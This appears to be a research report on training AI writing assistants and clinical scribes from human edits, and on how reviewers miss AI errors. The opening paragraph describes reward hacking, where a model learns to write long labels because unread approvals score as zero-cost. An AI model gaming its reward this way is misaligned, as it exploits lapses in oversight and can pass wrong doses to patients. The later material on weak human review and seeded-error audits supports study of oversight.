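Skipping is unlikely to be random, though. Suppose pharmacists read short labels and adjust their wording slightly, at an average cost of 0.05, but approve long ones without reading them. Long labels then have a cost of zero, even when the dose is wrong, so the cost method trains the model to write long labels, which is reward hacking. Late ensembling has the same weakness because it favours whichever model's drafts receive the fewest edits.

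Of the three methods, DPO is the safest for a developer who can't tell whether reviewers read the drafts they approved. But it discards every genuine approval, and those are the only records of what the model already does well. It also learns only from drafts that someone chose to correct, so its labels are selective and depend on what reviewers paid attention to.

*Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose which responses to send to a costly editor, who may be a person or a stronger model. It treats an unchanged response as one that the editor has inspected and confirmed. That assumption is fair when the developer has sent the response to an editor and paid for the inspection. When review is mandatory, an approval needs separate evidence that someone read the draft. Without that evidence, a developer should probably keep the approval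 out of fine-tuning.

### Writing the preferences down instead

PRELUDE, a framework by Gao and colleagues, assumes that a user's edits follow from preferences that can be described in words. The assistant's task is to infer that description, and the model is not retrained. Retraining a large model for each user would be expensive and could invalidate the safety testing it had passed. A written description costs little, and the user can read and correct it.

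CIPHER is their algorithm for doing this. For each new document, it works as follows:

1. It converts the context to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar past contexts (one or five, depending on the version).
2. It retrieves the preferences it inferred on those occasions. If there are several, a language model merges them into one description.
3. The assistant writes a draft with that description in its instructions, and the user edits the draft.
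4. If the edit distance is above a threshold, the language model writes a new description to explain the edits. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it had just used.
5. It stores the result with the context for later use.

GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user over 200 rounds. The simulated user first checked whether the draft satisfied the preferences and edited it only if it didn't. Gao's team needed the check because GPT-4, when simply told to edit, always changed something, even in a satisfactory draft.

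The best versions of CIPHER reduced total edit distance by 31.7 percent on summaries and 73 percent on emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Putting past edits into the assistant's instructions reduced it by about 20 percent on summaries and almost not at all on emails. Inferring one description of the user's preferences for all documents made summaries need more editing than no learning did, because what suits a children's news story doesn't suit a film review. On both tasks, CIPHER still needed about five times as much editing as an assistant given the true preferences.

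The descriptions were roughly right, though they included some elements from other documents. For film reviews, the user wanted direct, concise questions and answers, and by round 199 CIPHER's description of this preference was "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity".

Unread approvals can also introduce errors into CIPHER. Step 4 treats a barely edited draft as confirmation, so a wrong description that nobody objects to goes into the store, and CIPHER retrieves it for the next similar document. The team chose this rule because a language model asked to explain an absence of edits will conclude that the user has no preferences. These errors are easier to fix than those in a retrained model, because a supervisor can find the wrong description and delete it.

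Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, point out other weaknesses in learning from edits. Edit distance correlates only loosely (−0.43) with how well the assistant has understood the user, partly because two drafts written to the same description can need very different amounts of editing. Any draft the user accepts without edits has an edit distance of zero, so one that meets 65 percent of the preferences can score the same as one that meets all of them. The draft also influences what the user writes.

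They replaced editing with a test in which the simulated user writes each text independently. On that test, their method improved the assistant's writing by 33 percent over CIPHER. The method keeps revising the description until the assistant's text resembles the user's, and drops any preference that the user's other texts don't support. An employer can't ask staff to write their own version of every letter the assistant drafts, but it may have letters they wrote before the assistant was introduced.

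CIPHER appeals to deployers because they can use it with a rented model and without turning any edits into training data. The model's developer gains nothing, because the model makes the same mistakes for the next customer.

### Simulated users and employees

The simulated users in these studies differ from employees who are required to review AI output, and most of the differences make the methods look better than they would in a workplace. Simulated users have no deadline and gain nothing by approving quickly. Their preferences are fixed and written down, which makes their edits far more consistent than those of a group of employees.

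The "weak" user is more realistic, but it leaves out preferences at random. Over thousands of records, every preference on its list appears many times, so a good method can reconstruct the whole list. Baumler's participants seem to have stopped noticing traces of the model's style, so they missed them repeatedly. If all reviewers overlook the same kind of error, no method of combining their edits will recover it.

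The tasks are also almost entirely about style. The simulated users ask for bullet points, emojis or a warmer closing, and they rewrite much of the draft to get them. The untrained assistant's score of 0.95 on summaries means that the user made nearly as many changes as the draft had words. By comparison, students correcting patent translations had an edit rate of about 35 percent, and correcting a wrong dose changes only one word. The large gains from early ensembling may therefore not carry over to real corrections. In translation, where people did the correcting, preference training added little to fine-tuning.

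Testing with a second language model as the user, as Misra's team did, is a useful check, but the second model is also a simulation. Studies of simulated customers suggest that both could be quite unrealistic. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the same customer-service agent succeeded in 67 to 76 percent of tasks, depending on which model played the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people and found the simulated ones too cooperative, too alike and too generous in their ratings. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Chatting with an agent isn't the same as editing a document, but a simulated reviewer that follows instructions to edit carefully too readily would produce much better records than a real reviewer.

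The editing studies include little evidence from people. Three people edited a small set of summaries for Gao's team and left 60 percent of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77 percent of those written with the true preferences. But the researchers had told them which preferences to enforce. Misra and colleagues leave a human study to future work.

Even a cheaper experiment would help. A developer could take the simulated records, replace half or nine tenths of the edited texts with the original drafts, and train the assistant again. This would measure the harm done when a known share of drafts is approved unread, both when reviewers skip reading at random and when they are more likely to skip long or fluent drafts.

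None of this would make the simulated edits more realistic. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) object in *Actionable Feedback* that Gao's simulated edits are not based on how people edit in practice, and real users such as doctors often add facts that the model did not have.

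## Doctors' corrections to AI-drafted clinical notes

Doctors who use ambient scribes edit model-written text every day. An ambient scribe drafts the note for the patient's record from the conversation during a medical visit. A phone app records the conversation, speech recognition transcribes it, and a language model summarizes the transcript under the headings that doctors use. The doctor then corrects the draft and signs it.

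Much of the research on real edits comes from the University of California, Irvine. Clinicians there can insert up to four drafted sections into a note: the history of the present illness, the physical exam, the test results, and the assessment and plan, which gives the diagnosis and next steps. The hospital's record system keeps both the draft and the signed text.

AI-drafted notes need checking. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) describes errors from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, although the pilot's overall results were reassuring. One note recorded diabetes in a patient who didn't have it, another included an instruction to start taking aspirin that nobody had prescribed, and a third listed the wrong dose of metformin. *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* reports on a Veterans Health Administration study that used recordings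 of standardized visits to compare 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians. The scribes' notes were consistently worse, and the researchers recommended using scribes only for drafts that a clinician reviews and edits.

### What clinicians change, and why

Most of doctors' edits to AI-drafted notes change medical content, whereas the simulated users in the writing-assistant experiments mainly wanted a different style. For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight coders classified 713 edits in 200 notes from Irvine. Forty percent of the edits involved tests, procedures or orders, 30 percent symptoms, 27 percent medications and 26 percent diagnoses, and some edits fell into more than one category. Only 7 percent changed the tone or the degree of certainty.

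In one example, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day). The two texts don't show where the clinician got the dose. If the clinician said it aloud during the visit, the conversation supports the edit, and a better scribe would have recorded the dose. If the clinician looked it up afterwards, a scribe working only from the conversation had no way to get it right.

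*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Irvine clinicians. Some edits corrected misinterpretations of the conversation. One draft had recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. Another included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy, because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it.

Other edits added things that nobody had said. Oncology clinicians said billing requires more detail about consent than they would naturally go through with a patient ("list everything, just to be able to bill"). One doctor had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection. Twenty-five of the 30 clinicians mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary reasons for editing, while 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. These figures count clinicians, not edits, but they suggest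 that developers will often be wrong if they treat every edit as a correction of the model.

### Training on every edit

Abridge, which made the scribe those clinicians used, had already tried training on real edits. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) used 215 AI-drafted notes from the visits of 10 physicians. Doctors and human scribes had edited the notes as part of their normal work, without instructions from the researchers. The team used 70 of the notes for training and divided them into 1,279 short passages.

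Their method lines up each draft with its edited version and treats each word according to what the editor did with it. If p is the probability that the model gives a word, training minimizes

−log p for words the editor kept or added

−log(1 − p) for words the editor removed

In one case, a patient who was asked about chest pain answered "Not really. No", but the draft listed "chest pain". The editor changed it to "Denies chest pain". Training on the edited text raises the probability of all three words, including the missing "Denies", without penalizing anything in the draft. DPO, the preference method described earlier, would treat the whole draft as the worse text, although "chest pain" appears in both versions. This overlap matters for clinical notes because only about 6 percent of the edited text in this dataset differed from the draft.

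The gains were modest. On ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the clinicians' edited text from 0 to 100, a model fine-tuned on the edited text alone scored 57.8. Also penalizing the words the clinicians had removed raised the score to 58.4, a difference within the margin of error. Mixing in some of the model's original training data and applying the same method to it raised the score to 60.4. In a separate test with GPT-2, a very small model, the new method scored 39.4, compared with 37.9 for the better of two DPO versions.

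These scores measure how closely the summaries resemble what clinicians wrote, so they give little evidence about whether the model had learned to add details it could not have known. GPT-4 also ranked the summaries with access to the conversation and placed the new method higher, but no test counted unsupported statements. Yao and colleagues recognized one problem with treating every edit as right, which was that they could not tell whether a user had fixed an error or followed a personal preference. They wrote that future work should separate the two. They did not consider edits that are correct but draw on information the model never received.

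### Facts the model did not have

Jeong and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Abridge, estimate that more than 45 percent of the edited notes in their sample contain at least one ungrounded edit. They analyzed de-identified assessment and plan sections from 30,000 real visits between 2023 and 2026, covering more than 50 specialties.

A language model flagged 57 percent of the notes as containing an ungrounded edit. One of the researchers then checked 20 notes and found that the flag was right in 80 percent of cases. Multiplying the two percentages gives the estimate of 45.6 percent. The sample of 20 is small, so the estimate is imprecise. If 16 of 20 flags were right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the flag's accuracy runs from about 58 to 92 percent, which puts the share of notes with an ungrounded edit between 33 and 52 percent. The calculation also leaves out any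 ungrounded edits in notes the model failed to flag, so the true figure could be higher. Even 33 percent would be a serious problem for a developer who planned to train on all the notes.

Suppose the draft note for a patient with diabetes says "Continue metformin." The doctor opens a lab report and adds "HbA1c 8.2%", a measure of blood sugar over the past few months. Nobody mentioned the number during the visit, so it isn't in the transcript. Fine-tuning on the signed note still makes the model more likely to write "HbA1c 8.2%" when given a similar transcript.

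The numbers differ across thousands of similar edits, and a patient's number can't be worked out from the transcript. The model can only learn that notes about diabetes tend to include an HbA1c result, and which values are common. Given the next patient's transcript, it may therefore produce a believable result that no laboratory measured. The reviewer then has to catch a false number that looks like any other lab result, which is probably harder than noticing that a result is missing.

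The doctor in this example did nothing wrong, and more careful review would not help. Direct preference optimization (DPO) would not help either, because it would train the model to favor the version with the number over the one without it.

### Sorting the edits

Jeong and colleagues propose sorting edits before training on them. They begin by dividing the changes in each note into "atomic" edits, each being the smallest change that a clinician made for a single reason. They then classify each edit in three ways:

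- **Clinical or non-clinical.** A clinical edit changes the medical content. It may correct a fact, add something missing, cut something inessential, make a statement more or less specific, or change how confident it sounds. A non-clinical edit changes only the format or style.
- **Grounded or ungrounded.** This applies to clinical edits and depends on whether the model's inputs support the change.
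- **Shared or personal.** Most clinicians would make a shared edit (the paper calls it "global"), while a personal edit reflects one clinician's habits.

Some hypothetical edits show how the distinctions combine.

| Edit | Clinical? | Grounded? | Shared or personal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin", which a nurse's note names | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| The doctor adds a lab result received by telephone | Yes | No | Shared |
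| The doctor cuts a true but minor detail | Yes | Yes | Personal |
| Paragraphs become bullet points | No | Does not apply | Personal |

The vancomycin edit is the most useful for training a general model. The bullet points might help a developer adapt the scribe to one doctor. The lab result given by phone would be a bad training target for any model without access to the call.

### An experiment with hospital summaries

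Abridge's notes are private, so the team built a dataset from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small open-weight models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) used each patient's earlier notes to draft the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. The dataset covers 5,821 admissions, though each model's drafts exclude those with notes too long for it to process.

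GPT-5.5 then simulated the clinician's edits. It first changed the facts in each draft to match the summary a real clinician had written for that admission, then changed the layout and phrasing to match. The researchers call the result semi-synthetic, because a model made the edits but the added facts come from clinicians. Nurse practitioners with hospital experience examined 25 of the edits and judged all of them reasonable.

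GPT-5.5 also did the sorting. This "tagger" received the draft, the edited version and the patient's earlier notes, and it labeled each atomic edit. The team compared its labels with those of human experts:

| Distinction | Tagger agrees with experts | Experts agree unanimously |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 75% (18 of 24) | 84% |
| Grounded or ungrounded (edits to Gemma's drafts) | 78% (117 of 150) | 63% |
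| Shared or personal | 52% (13 of 25) | 64% |

Agreement on groundedness was 80 and 75 percent for edits to the other two models' drafts. The figure for telling shared edits from personal ones is no better than chance, since the sample contained nearly equal numbers of each. The experts often disagreed about these edits too, so part of the difficulty may come from the distinction itself.

The filter uses the labels to undo unwanted edits and keep the rest. To undo an edit, it removes text the clinician added and restores draft text the clinician deleted or replaced. In the diabetes example, it would remove "HbA1c 8.2%" from the training target but keep a grounded correction in the next sentence. A developer who instead discarded every note with an ungrounded edit would lose nearly half the notes and the good corrections in them.

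If the tagger mislabels a grounded correction as ungrounded, the filter undoes the correction and puts the model's original mistake back into the training target. The filter also leaves in any error that the clinician failed to correct.

### What training on raw and filtered edits did

The team used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on three versions of the data: the raw edited summaries, those without ungrounded edits, and those without ungrounded or personal edits. Training on the raw edited summaries made all three models' summaries more like clinicians' summaries, but less faithful to the patient's notes on each of three automatic measures of groundedness.

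The results for Qwen show the effect of filtering. MEDCON measures how well a summary's medical terms match those in the clinician's summary, from 0 to 1. The last column is an accuracy rating from 1 to 5, assigned by a model.

| Training data for Qwen | MEDCON | Claims supported by earlier notes | Accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 90% | 3.4 |
| Raw edits | 0.380 | 75% | 1.9 |
| Half the ungrounded edits undone | 0.372 | 81% | 2.4 |
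| All flagged ungrounded edits undone | 0.371 | 88% | 3.3 |
| The same, with Claude Opus 4.8 as tagger and filter | 0.373 | 84% | 2.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement in MEDCON remained after the researchers undid the ungrounded edits. This makes sense because a model can't learn to supply facts that its inputs don't contain. Guessing those facts wouldn't have raised the score either, since the researchers had removed unsupported claims from the clinicians' summaries before scoring.

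The choice of tagger mattered more. When Claude Opus 4.8 sorted and filtered the edits, groundedness only partly recovered. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because it was sorting edits it had made itself. If so, Opus's results are a better guide to what a developer should expect from real edits.

The percentages also don't account for summary length. The untrained Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words, compared with 280 after training on raw edits and 220 after training with the ungrounded edits undone. If the summaries all make about the same number of claims per word, a summary from the model trained with those edits undone contains more than twice as many unsupported claims as one from the untrained model, even though the percentages are nearly the same. The longer summary is probably more useful, but its reviewer has more to check.

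Undoing personal edits as well made Qwen and Llama slightly more grounded but reduced the improvement in matching clinicians. The tagger could barely distinguish personal edits from shared ones, so this filter probably removed many useful corrections.

Nurse practitioners also compared each trained model's summaries with the untrained model's, judging only how well the patient's notes supported each summary. Three nurse practitioners judged every comparison.

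| Training data | Better grounded than untrained | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 of 10 admissions | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits undone | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits undone | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The untrained model was better grounded than the raw-edit model in eight of the ten admissions. Ten is too few to settle much, since chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. But the untrained model also scored better on the automatic measures, which covered many more summaries, so training on raw edits does seem to have done harm in this dataset.

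The harm isn't specific to editing. When the team trained the models on the summaries that clinicians had written themselves, groundedness again fell for every model on every measure. Clinicians know things that aren't in the notes, and they write them down whether they are editing or starting from scratch. (The effect may be somewhat exaggerated here, because MIMIC-III may lack some of the notes that the clinicians had.)

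Another remedy is to give the model more of what the clinician can see. The interview study at Irvine recommends connecting scribes more closely with patients' records. A scribe with access to the lab system could have included the HbA1c result, and an edit adding it would then be grounded. The label "ungrounded" is therefore valid only for a particular set of inputs. A developer who gives a new scribe access to lab results would have to re-sort the old edits, which is possible only if someone stored the inputs.

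### How real edits differ from the simulated ones

The simulated clinician mostly added text. It lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, and Gemma's from 192 to 369, because the drafts were much shorter than the clinicians' own summaries.

Clinicians tend to cut text from AI-drafted notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 drafted sections with the signed versions at Irvine. The signed versions contained 28 percent fewer everyday medical terms and 29 percent fewer professional terms. Clinicians replaced only about 1.2 percent of the everyday terms they removed with a professional equivalent, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure".

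A model can't learn to invent a lab result from a deletion, so training on raw edits from a scribe might do less harm than it did in the MIMIC-III experiment, though it would probably still do some. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted about 216,000 deleted sentences and 166,000 new ones across 62,811 sections from Irvine, or between two and three new sentences per section. Some of the new sentences must be heavily reworded versions of deleted ones, and the counts don't show how many contain facts from outside the conversation.

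Deletions are also ambiguous, because the record doesn't show whether a sentence was cut for length or because it was false. One interviewed clinician found the drafts "too wordy and paragraphy". Yao's method would penalize the model equally for both kinds of deletion.

Clinicians also change how certain a note sounds. Several of those interviewed complained that when they said "possibly", the scribe wrote a definite diagnosis. These interviews are better evidence than the hedging study that clinicians add caution on purpose. In the passages that clinicians reworded in that study, the most common substitution was "possibly" for "likely", and the number of hedging terms rose from 6,990 to 10,381. But the passages also became about 43 percent longer, so there were roughly three hedging terms per 100 words both before and after. The study also counted "or" and "if" as hedging terms, though they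 often don't express doubt. The interviews also show why such edits are hard to sort. An added "possibly" is a grounded edit if it restores what the doctor said aloud, but not if it was added for legal protection.

The amount of editing varied greatly from one clinician to another. Cho and colleagues grouped 207 Irvine clinicians by how much they changed the everyday terms in their drafts:

| Group | Clinicians | Average change in everyday terms | Sections with no change |
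|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate editors | 175 | −16.5 | 5.5% |
| Heavy editors | 28 | −133.2 | 1.7% |
| Minimal editors | 4 | About 0 | 100% |

The groups did not differ significantly by specialty, so personal habit is a likely explanation. A developer who pooled the records would learn far more from each heavily edited note than from a moderately edited one, but would not know whether the heavy editors had found more errors or preferred shorter notes. The four minimal editors may have received good drafts, or they may not have read the drafts.

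Drafts that clinicians rejected completely may be missing from these studies. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026), which uses data from the same hospital system, excludes every section whose final text was empty. If clinicians deleted the whole draft in some of those sections, the dataset lacks the model's worst failures, an example of the selective labels problem.

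The MIMIC-III experiment used only summaries of hospital stays, and writing these is a different task from writing a note about a single conversation. Five of its six researchers list an affiliation with Abridge, and the sixth acknowledges funding from the company. Abridge would benefit if clinicians' edits turned out to be good training data, so the finding against raw edits is more believable, while the filter's success needs outside confirmation more. Other researchers could rebuild the hospital dataset, since the paper includes the instructions given to GPT-5.5. They can't check the 45 percent estimate without Abridge's private notes, and health-privacy law limits who can collect similar ones. Abridge could repeat the training experiment on real edits, because it already has the drafts and the signed notes.

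## Doctors sending AI-drafted messages with planted errors

The edits in a signed note show what the doctor changed but not which errors the doctor missed, because missed errors and correct sentences are both left unchanged. To measure the share of errors doctors catch, someone has to know where the errors are before the review begins, and the easiest way to know is to plant them.

Many American health systems let patients write to their doctors through a website or app called a patient portal, and by 2025 more than 100 systems were using generative AI to help staff with these messages. For a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious planted errors, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI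 patient portal messages*. One had a typo in a medication's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

### What the physicians sent

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed an average of 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts. One physician fixed all four errors.

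Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians (seven to nine of the 20) sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since 13 to 15 failed to fix each error, roughly four to eight must have edited the draft but sent it without properly correcting the mistake. These edited drafts could do more damage in training than the unedited ones, because a cautious developer might leave out unedited drafts but keep edited ones, taking the edits as a sign that the physician was paying attention. Fine-tuning on them would teach the model the errors along with the improvements.

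Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent (15 people) said the drafts were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a message with an uncorrected error, so a deployer who surveyed its reviewers would learn very little about how many errors they miss.

This was a small simulation with fictitious patients. If five of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 11 to 47 percent, so a difference between five and seven catches could easily be due to chance. Doctors might be more careful when the consequences are real or when they know the patient. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained a planted error, and doctors may be less alert in ordinary work if errors are rarer there.

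### Which errors stay out of the record

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. This doesn't support the expectation that omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong, though four drafts are too few to rule out a real difference.

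Reviewers miss many omissions even when they are looking for them. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians, all co-authors, compared AI summaries with the source text and highlighted important sentences that the summaries had left out. They found 50.4 percent of the omissions. When software flagged possible omissions for them, the clinicians' highlights and the flags together covered 79 percent. Few people who check drafts at work have a source text marked up this way or are told to look for gaps.

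There is better evidence that people miss errors that look plausible. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29 percent of planted errors when the rating was off by two points, 41 percent at three points and 55 percent at four.

Supporting evidence can make a wrong answer more plausible. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then revise their answers after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Overall, the AI raised accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 48 decisions the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. When the physician thought none of the sources supported the AI, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept the right answer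 in only 8 of 23. The counts are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those already persuaded may have been more likely to see support. Still, in 15 of those 23 cases the physician gave up a right answer, and a review record would contain only their agreement with the AI.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion against one's own judgment or other evidence, and training doesn't remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations in three cases contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic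 reasoning and the others 84.9 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The scores average all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably nearer 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger still for those who read the bad advice.

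Some errors go unrecorded even though the reviewer has doubts. Participants in *Is That Clear?* (2026) could request changes to AI responses that contained planted faults. They noticed or suspected a problem in 73 percent of the faulty responses but named the fault in only 38 percent. When they only suspected a problem, they named the fault at most 4 percent of the time. In another version of the test, the AI asked clarifying questions before responding. Participants named 23 percent of the faults connected with those questions, compared with 37 percent of the others, perhaps because they assumed the AI had used their answers.

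### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1 percent of those images, and they missed a smaller share as cancerous cells became more common. Psychologists have found the same pattern in radiology tasks and airport baggage screening, although sorting images isn't the same as reading a draft.

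People also miss errors when nothing draws attention to them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes introduced a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. They readily identified the faulty code when the failure was visible, but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check things. Another had checked the AI's work at first but relaxed once it seemed reliable: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

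This is a problem for a developer who tracks a model's progress by counting corrections. Suppose a new version makes 80 errors per thousand drafts where the old one made 100, and reviewers relax because the drafts look better, catching 30 percent of errors instead of 50. Recorded corrections drop from 50 to 24, so the developer would conclude that errors had roughly halved when they had fallen by only a fifth.

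### Estimating what reviewers missed

There are two fairly simple ways to estimate the errors that nobody corrected. The first uses seeded errors, known mistakes that someone adds to the review queue on purpose. Suppose a hospital plants 50 and its reviewers catch 30, a catch rate of 60 percent. The reviewers also flag 120 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, then

total real errors ≈ 120 ÷ (30/50) = 200

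and about 80 got through. Fifty seeds don't give a precise answer. The 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 46 to 72 percent, which puts the total anywhere from about 165 to 260. Someone also has to confirm that the 120 flags are real errors, since the experts in *EduPanel* disputed 10 percent of the AI's correct ratings.

The method assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If the hospital's planted errors resembled *EduPanel*'s largest errors (55 percent caught) while the real errors resembled its smallest (29 percent), the estimated number of real errors would be about half the true number. People who invent errors for a test probably tend to invent noticeable ones, which would make the reviewers look better than they are. Real errors that reviewers missed in the past and that were discovered later would be better ones to plant.

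Planting errors can also change how people review. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical image-labeling app. A third of the images had known answers, and users got feedback on those. Among the rest, the share showing cancerous cells stayed at 20 percent. When the researchers raised that share among the known images from 20 to 50 percent, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. A hospital might welcome that effect, but the catch rate it measured would then apply only to weeks when the queue contained planted errors. The hospital would also need software to stop those errors from reaching patients.

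The second method has two people review the same drafts without seeing each other's work. Suppose one finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, and 20 errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 20 of the second's 30, or two thirds. If 40 errors are two thirds of the total, then

total errors ≈ (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so about 10 escaped both.

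The estimate assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to catch an error the first caught than one the first missed. This fails when some errors are harder than others for everyone to catch. If the drafts also contained 40 omissions that neither reviewer would ever notice, the two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100. Reviewers with the same training and deadlines are likely to miss the same errors. In the cell experiments, the students' errors were similar enough that, when cancerous cells were rare, a majority vote of seven students missed more of them than the average student did.

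Both methods therefore tend to underestimate what reviewers missed, though a seeded test can overestimate it if the planted errors are unusually subtle. An advantage of seeding is that the developer can choose which kinds of error to test. It can reveal a kind of error that two reviewers both miss, but only if someone thinks to plant it.

### An audit of the drafts themselves

Another option is to look for errors without relying on the reviewer who signs off. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes by comparing their notes with transcripts of the consultations. The scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations, some recorded with real clinicians and actors and some written for the study. A language model checked every note 12 times, usually for one type of error at a time. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important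 enough to examine further. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled their disagreements.

The models upheld 618 findings, and 31.3 percent of the notes contained at least one. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which might have prevented the invented identities and dates. Excluding those errors, 24.8 percent of the notes contained at least one upheld finding.

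Fox and colleagues then tested how much the result depended on the standard. They varied the model's instructions on 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors. Under the strict instruction, the model had to refute a candidate if there was any defensible way to do so. Under the lenient one, it had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

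| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to break ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The failure rate ranges from 28 to 97 percent partly because the audit fails a note if even one of its candidate errors is upheld. The average note had about 11 candidates, so when the model upholds four in five, almost every note fails. The two instructions also differ on what counts as an error. For text under the wrong heading, the strict panel upheld 4.3 percent of candidates and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5 percent.

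Clinicians seem to be closer to the lenient standard. A physician who co-wrote the paper and a clinician from outside the study judged that all 13 of the candidates they reviewed from those the strict panel had rated important but rejected were genuine failures. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw across these checks. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that nearly all the items were real errors or that clinicians tend to accept a flag when asked to check it.

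The choice of standard also changes the catch rate. The lenient review of those 115 notes upheld 1,023 findings, including all 134 that the strict panel had upheld. A doctor who corrected exactly those 134 would have a catch rate of 100 percent by the strict standard and 13 percent by the lenient one. Keeping the same standard over time helps a developer compare versions of a model, but the ranking can still depend on which standard the developer chose. Two of the three scribes changed places in the ranking when the standard changed.

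Fox and colleagues didn't measure which errors clinicians catch before signing. They expect fluent errors, such as an invented date, to get through, but say this is an inference. A deployer that keeps transcripts, drafts and signed notes could measure this by auditing both the draft and the signed version of each note. Auditing all 565 notes cost about $530 in model calls. The audit would still miss any error that none of the 12 searches flagged, and it couldn't check facts that a doctor added from outside the conversation.

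### Drafts that nobody used

The physicians in Biro's simulation were given a draft every time, but in practice staff can ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. When shown a draft, they chose to start from it 19.4 percent of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similarly low use in other live pilots and reports that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. Such frequent editing is hard to reconcile with the 35 to 45 percent who sent faulty drafts unedited in the simulation, so Biro's catch rate may not apply to everyday work.

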